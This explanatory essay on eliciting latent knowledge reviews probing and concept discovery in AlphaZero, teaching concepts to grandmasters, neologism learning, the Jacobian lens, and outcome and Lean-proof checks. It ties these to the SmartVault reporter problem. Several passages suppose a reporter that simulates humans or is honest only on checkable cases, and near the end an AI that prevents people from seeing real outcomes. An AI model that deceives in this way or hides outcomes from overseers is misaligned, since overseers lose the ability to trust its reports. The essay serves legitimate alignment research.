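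## Models that know more than any expert

A simulated world comes with a record of the right answers. Nobody has such a record for a model that has learned more than the best experts, because the experts can't write down answers they don't know. Researchers therefore need another way to tell whether the knowledge they extract from the model is real.

The best-studied example is AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then tries out sequences of moves, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaZero started with random weights and learned only by playing against itself, so none of its knowledge can come from pretraining leakage.

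### Human concepts in a self-taught player

Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to human chess players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to read human chess concepts from its activations, such as whether a player is in check or how safe the king is. They took some of these concepts from the code of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 themselves. The probes recovered many of the concepts at least partly, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. Its relative piece values also ended up close to the ones beginners learn.

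Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network early in training, then harder as AlphaZero got stronger. McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activations down into recurring patterns without human labels, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in another grandmaster-level chess network. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65% accuracy. They describe the network as drifting towards "alien representations".

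That may be right, but a falling probe score is weak evidence for it. Linear probes for disc colour failed in Othello because recovering the colour took a single multiplication, which a linear probe can't do. McGrath and colleagues found another ordinary explanation in their probe's worst errors on Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe was too favorable to White, Black was about to lose a queen in an exchange. They think AlphaZero's network does some short-range lookahead, whereas in Stockfish the search does this. If so, the network used more information to compute a concept people already use.

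### Searching without labels

Probes like these can find only concepts that somebody has thought to label. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described a way to look for unlabelled concepts in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, and published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that AlphaZero stores it as a direction in its activations. A weighted sum of the activations then measures how strongly the concept is present.

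To find the weights, they use AlphaZero's own preferences. In any position, its search considers many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers pair this line of play with one that AlphaZero rated worse, and look for weights *w* that satisfy the following condition at every move:

*w* · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ *w* · (activations on the worse line)

If a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. They skip pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally, because it might have chosen between them arbitrarily. Many sets of weights can meet the conditions, so the method picks one whose weights are small in total, which leaves most of them at zero.

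People still choose which positions and layers to search, even though nobody has to label the positions. Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero with slightly different strengths preferred different moves, since these might involve something AlphaZero learned late in training. They also concentrated on two layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games did. In one of these layers, describing the activations took 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%.

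*Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a forum post about the study, connects it to eliciting latent knowledge. The post cites Collin Burns's argument that methods like this, which need no human labels, should continue to work on superhuman systems. The search itself may continue to work, but it produces a great many directions, and someone still has to find out which of them mean anything.

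### Two filters

Schut and colleagues first checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished version in positions that exemplified the concept. They trained the student to imitate the finished version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

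A weak player will probably improve after any lessons from a stronger one, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. However, the students who studied a concept also did better than them on random positions. The concept's examples may therefore have been better chess lessons in general, which makes it less certain that the students learned one particular idea.

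The other filter is for novelty. The researchers try to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in human games, then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

Suppose the concept's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). Rebuilding the concept from the human direction misses the 0.8, a squared error of 0.64. Rebuilding it from AlphaZero's direction misses the 0.6, a squared error of 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive however many main directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

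This filter measures what appears in people's games, which isn't quite the same as what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it.

### Teaching world champions

In the weak-to-strong experiments on chess, weaker models supervised stronger ones. Schut and colleagues instead made the stronger player the teacher and tried to teach 13 concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that none of the others saw.

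The players first attempted four puzzles per concept on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles, without any explanation or label showing which concept a puzzle belonged to. Finally, they attempted four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
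| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the 6-percentage-point gain it reports for that player fits 7 out of 16. If 16 is correct, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If players gained 11 puzzles in total, with that many rises, ties and falls, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain would probably still be more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published error suggests.

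The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters comparable to the students who trained on random positions. Seeing any 12 of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have encouraged the grandmasters to look for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5 first, then retreated to e3 after a black pawn advanced to h6 to attack it. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later come out ahead by giving up the queen, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

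Chess players already have words for every part of this plan, much as doctors already had the ideas behind the retinal differences. The combination is what surprised the players. So these chess concepts were at most undiscovered, and a few people may now have learned them.

Teaching can therefore substitute for an answer key, but success is more informative than failure. If people improve on new puzzles more than a control group does, the lesson must have contained something real. If they don't improve, the concept may be too hard for them or not a real concept, or four puzzles may be too few to tell.

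The failures could be the most interesting cases, because a concept that a network learns quickly but world champions still can't use after months of study might be beyond human reach. Schut and colleagues tested both networks and people, but their players had too little time and too few puzzles for the study to identify such a case.

### Inventing words for what a model has learned

The grandmasters learned from examples because the researchers had no adequate words for the concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried adding new terms to a language model in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

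Hewitt and colleagues added one new word to the model's vocabulary and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusted only the numbers for the new word. Each training example contained a question, a request that used the new word to name the kind of answer wanted, and an answer of that kind. They trained a word for each of seven simple concepts, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers, with 2,100 examples per concept. They then tested the words on 100 new questions and calculated how much of the gap between the model's usual score and the training answers' score each word closed.

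The average was 92%, but the word for long answers reached only 36%. A program scored whatever it could count, such as the number of sentences, and another language model rated the rest.

The researchers then prompted the model to define its new words. It had never been given definitions of them, but it could often produce useful ones. The researchers checked each description using *plug-in evaluation*, which means putting the description in the prompt in place of the word and measuring the share of the gap it closed. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

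Plug-in evaluation is promising for unfamiliar concepts because nobody has to know the correct description beforehand. A description passes if it has the same effect on the model as the word it replaces.

A description can pass this test and still mislead people. When the model had learned a word for single-sentence answers and was asked for synonyms, it listed "lack" among them. The researchers then asked it for "a lack answer", and its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on a different model, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A reporter that used words this way could describe a theft correctly by the model's own usage but give the vault's owner completely the wrong idea.

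Nearly all the concepts in these experiments came from people, who had asked a language model to write flattering or brief answers. The main exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. People can define this concept, but they can't tell which of two answers fits it by reading them. The concept is closer to the ones that worry ARC, and experimenters can still score it by running the stronger model.

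### What a model is ready to say

A new word helps only if the model can connect it to something it knows. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which internal representations a model can put into words.

The Jacobian lens refines the logit lens. It estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's chance of producing each word, either immediately or later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to separate a general readiness to say a word from what the model is doing in one particular prompt. Given a new set of activations, the lens produces a ranked list of words.

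These lists often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, when a model read the raw sequence of a protein, the lens showed the protein's biological function.

Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens picks out. When they suppressed that part, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is encouraging for training a reporter, because planning to rob a vault takes complex reasoning, so a model might have to represent much of the plan in a form it could also report.

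But the result is little evidence about concepts that have no words. The lens finds a direction for each single token in the model's vocabulary, though the researchers also describe extensions to longer phrases. It therefore has the same trouble with nameless concepts as the logit lens. A language model also learned its vocabulary from people, unlike AlphaZero, which has no vocabulary.

A representation that the model can't report may still be ordinary. Language models track many mundane things, such as a word's part of speech or the number of characters in a line. Researchers could test for knowledge in concepts people lack by suppressing everything the lens picks out and looking for difficult predictions that the model still gets right but no probe can account for. Even then, they might have missed an ordinary explanation, as with Othello.

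### Waiting for the outcome

People can sometimes check an answer about the physical world by waiting for the outcome. Suppose a model proposes 100 new alloys, and a reporter predicts whether each will survive a stress test. In this invented example, the best engineers are right about 60 of them and the reporter is right about 95. The reporter must have used something the engineers didn't know, because a reporter that simulated them would have got only about 60 right. Nobody had tested the alloys before, so the model can't have read the results.

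The engineers don't have to understand why an alloy holds, so this check, unlike teaching, can give a good score to knowledge that the model represents in concepts no human could learn.

Even if the SmartVault's camera shows a diamond, as the predictor forecast, the diamond may be missing. To score the reporter, someone has to open the vault or use another instrument that the plan hasn't affected.

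People also have to be able to tolerate a bad result and see it in time. Engineers can break a hundred alloy samples, but nobody can try a hundred plans that might each end in disaster, and an effect that takes 50 years to appear comes too late to help choose a reporter. The cases that people can score this way will mostly be quick, cheap and reversible, and a reporter might be honest about those but not about the others.

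### Proofs that a computer accepts

In mathematics, a check can be immediate and doesn't put anyone at risk. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer can verify every step. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released ten solutions to longstanding problems in August 2026, along with Lean proofs that had no unverified steps.

A much larger release followed on October 6. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and that a day later OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another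 14.

Mathematicians have yet to assess most of this work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who recommends treating the claim that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results. His doubt is about how OpenAI obtained the proofs, so it doesn't affect the validity of a Lean proof, which anyone can check without trusting the model or the company.

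The theorems are still stated in human terms. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions the Unique Games Conjecture and a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. People posed these problems and know what a solution would mean. They also have to check the formal version of each statement, because if it leaves out a condition, Lean may accept a valid proof of something easier.

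The steps in between are less restricted. A proof could define a new kind of object, prove 300 facts about it and use them to reach the theorem, and Lean would accept the proof even if no mathematician could see what the object was for. A verified proof can therefore use concepts people lack, as long as it starts and ends with ones they have. It isn't yet known whether any of the new manuscripts do this. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI maintain that arguments from machines don't remove the need for human understanding.

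A proof is also part of the model's output, whereas latent knowledge may never appear there. Experimenters could get closer to the original problem by asking a reporter whether each of 1,000 open conjectures is true before anyone looks for a proof. Later proofs and disproofs would show which answers were right, but only for the conjectures that somebody managed to settle, which would probably be the easier ones.

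### The concepts that never get through

These checks can confirm only what people can learn, observe or formalise. The limitation is most severe for teaching, because a concept that people can't learn can't pass a teaching test. As with the codes worked out in simulated worlds, researchers see only the successes, which don't show how much of what machines know people could learn.

Better experiments won't solve this, because the filter is part of the definition of success. The search methods may exclude more concepts, since Schut and colleagues look only for linear directions with few nonzero weights and could miss a concept that AlphaZero stores in a more complex form.

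A weaker version of the same objection applies to experiments and proof checkers. They can't verify a fact that has no observable consequences and that nobody could write down, but like any answer key, they limit only which claims people can check.

The natural reply is that in the case people fear, where AI systems do something terrible by incomprehensible means, people will presumably be able to recognise at least some of the results. Even if a thief took the diamond using physics that no human could learn, the owner would find an empty pedestal on opening the vault.

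This seems largely right, and it makes outcomes and proofs more useful than teaching as ways to test reporters. It doesn't cover losses that people would notice only if they had the missing concept, as with the owner whose jade turned into a different mineral. It also requires people to see the real outcome, which a capable enough AI might prevent.

Chess offers a way to test the reply without those dangers, because the result of a game is easy to state however obscure the reasons for it are. Computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces by exhaustive calculation. Experimenters could train a reporter on AlphaZero's activations, using grandmasters' judgments of who should win in positions they understand. They could then test it on positions that grandmasters get wrong, choosing ones that depend on a concept another network had learned but the grandmasters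 had not, even after long study. A reporter that simulated the grandmasters would repeat their mistakes, and experimenters could detect this by comparing its answers with the computed results.
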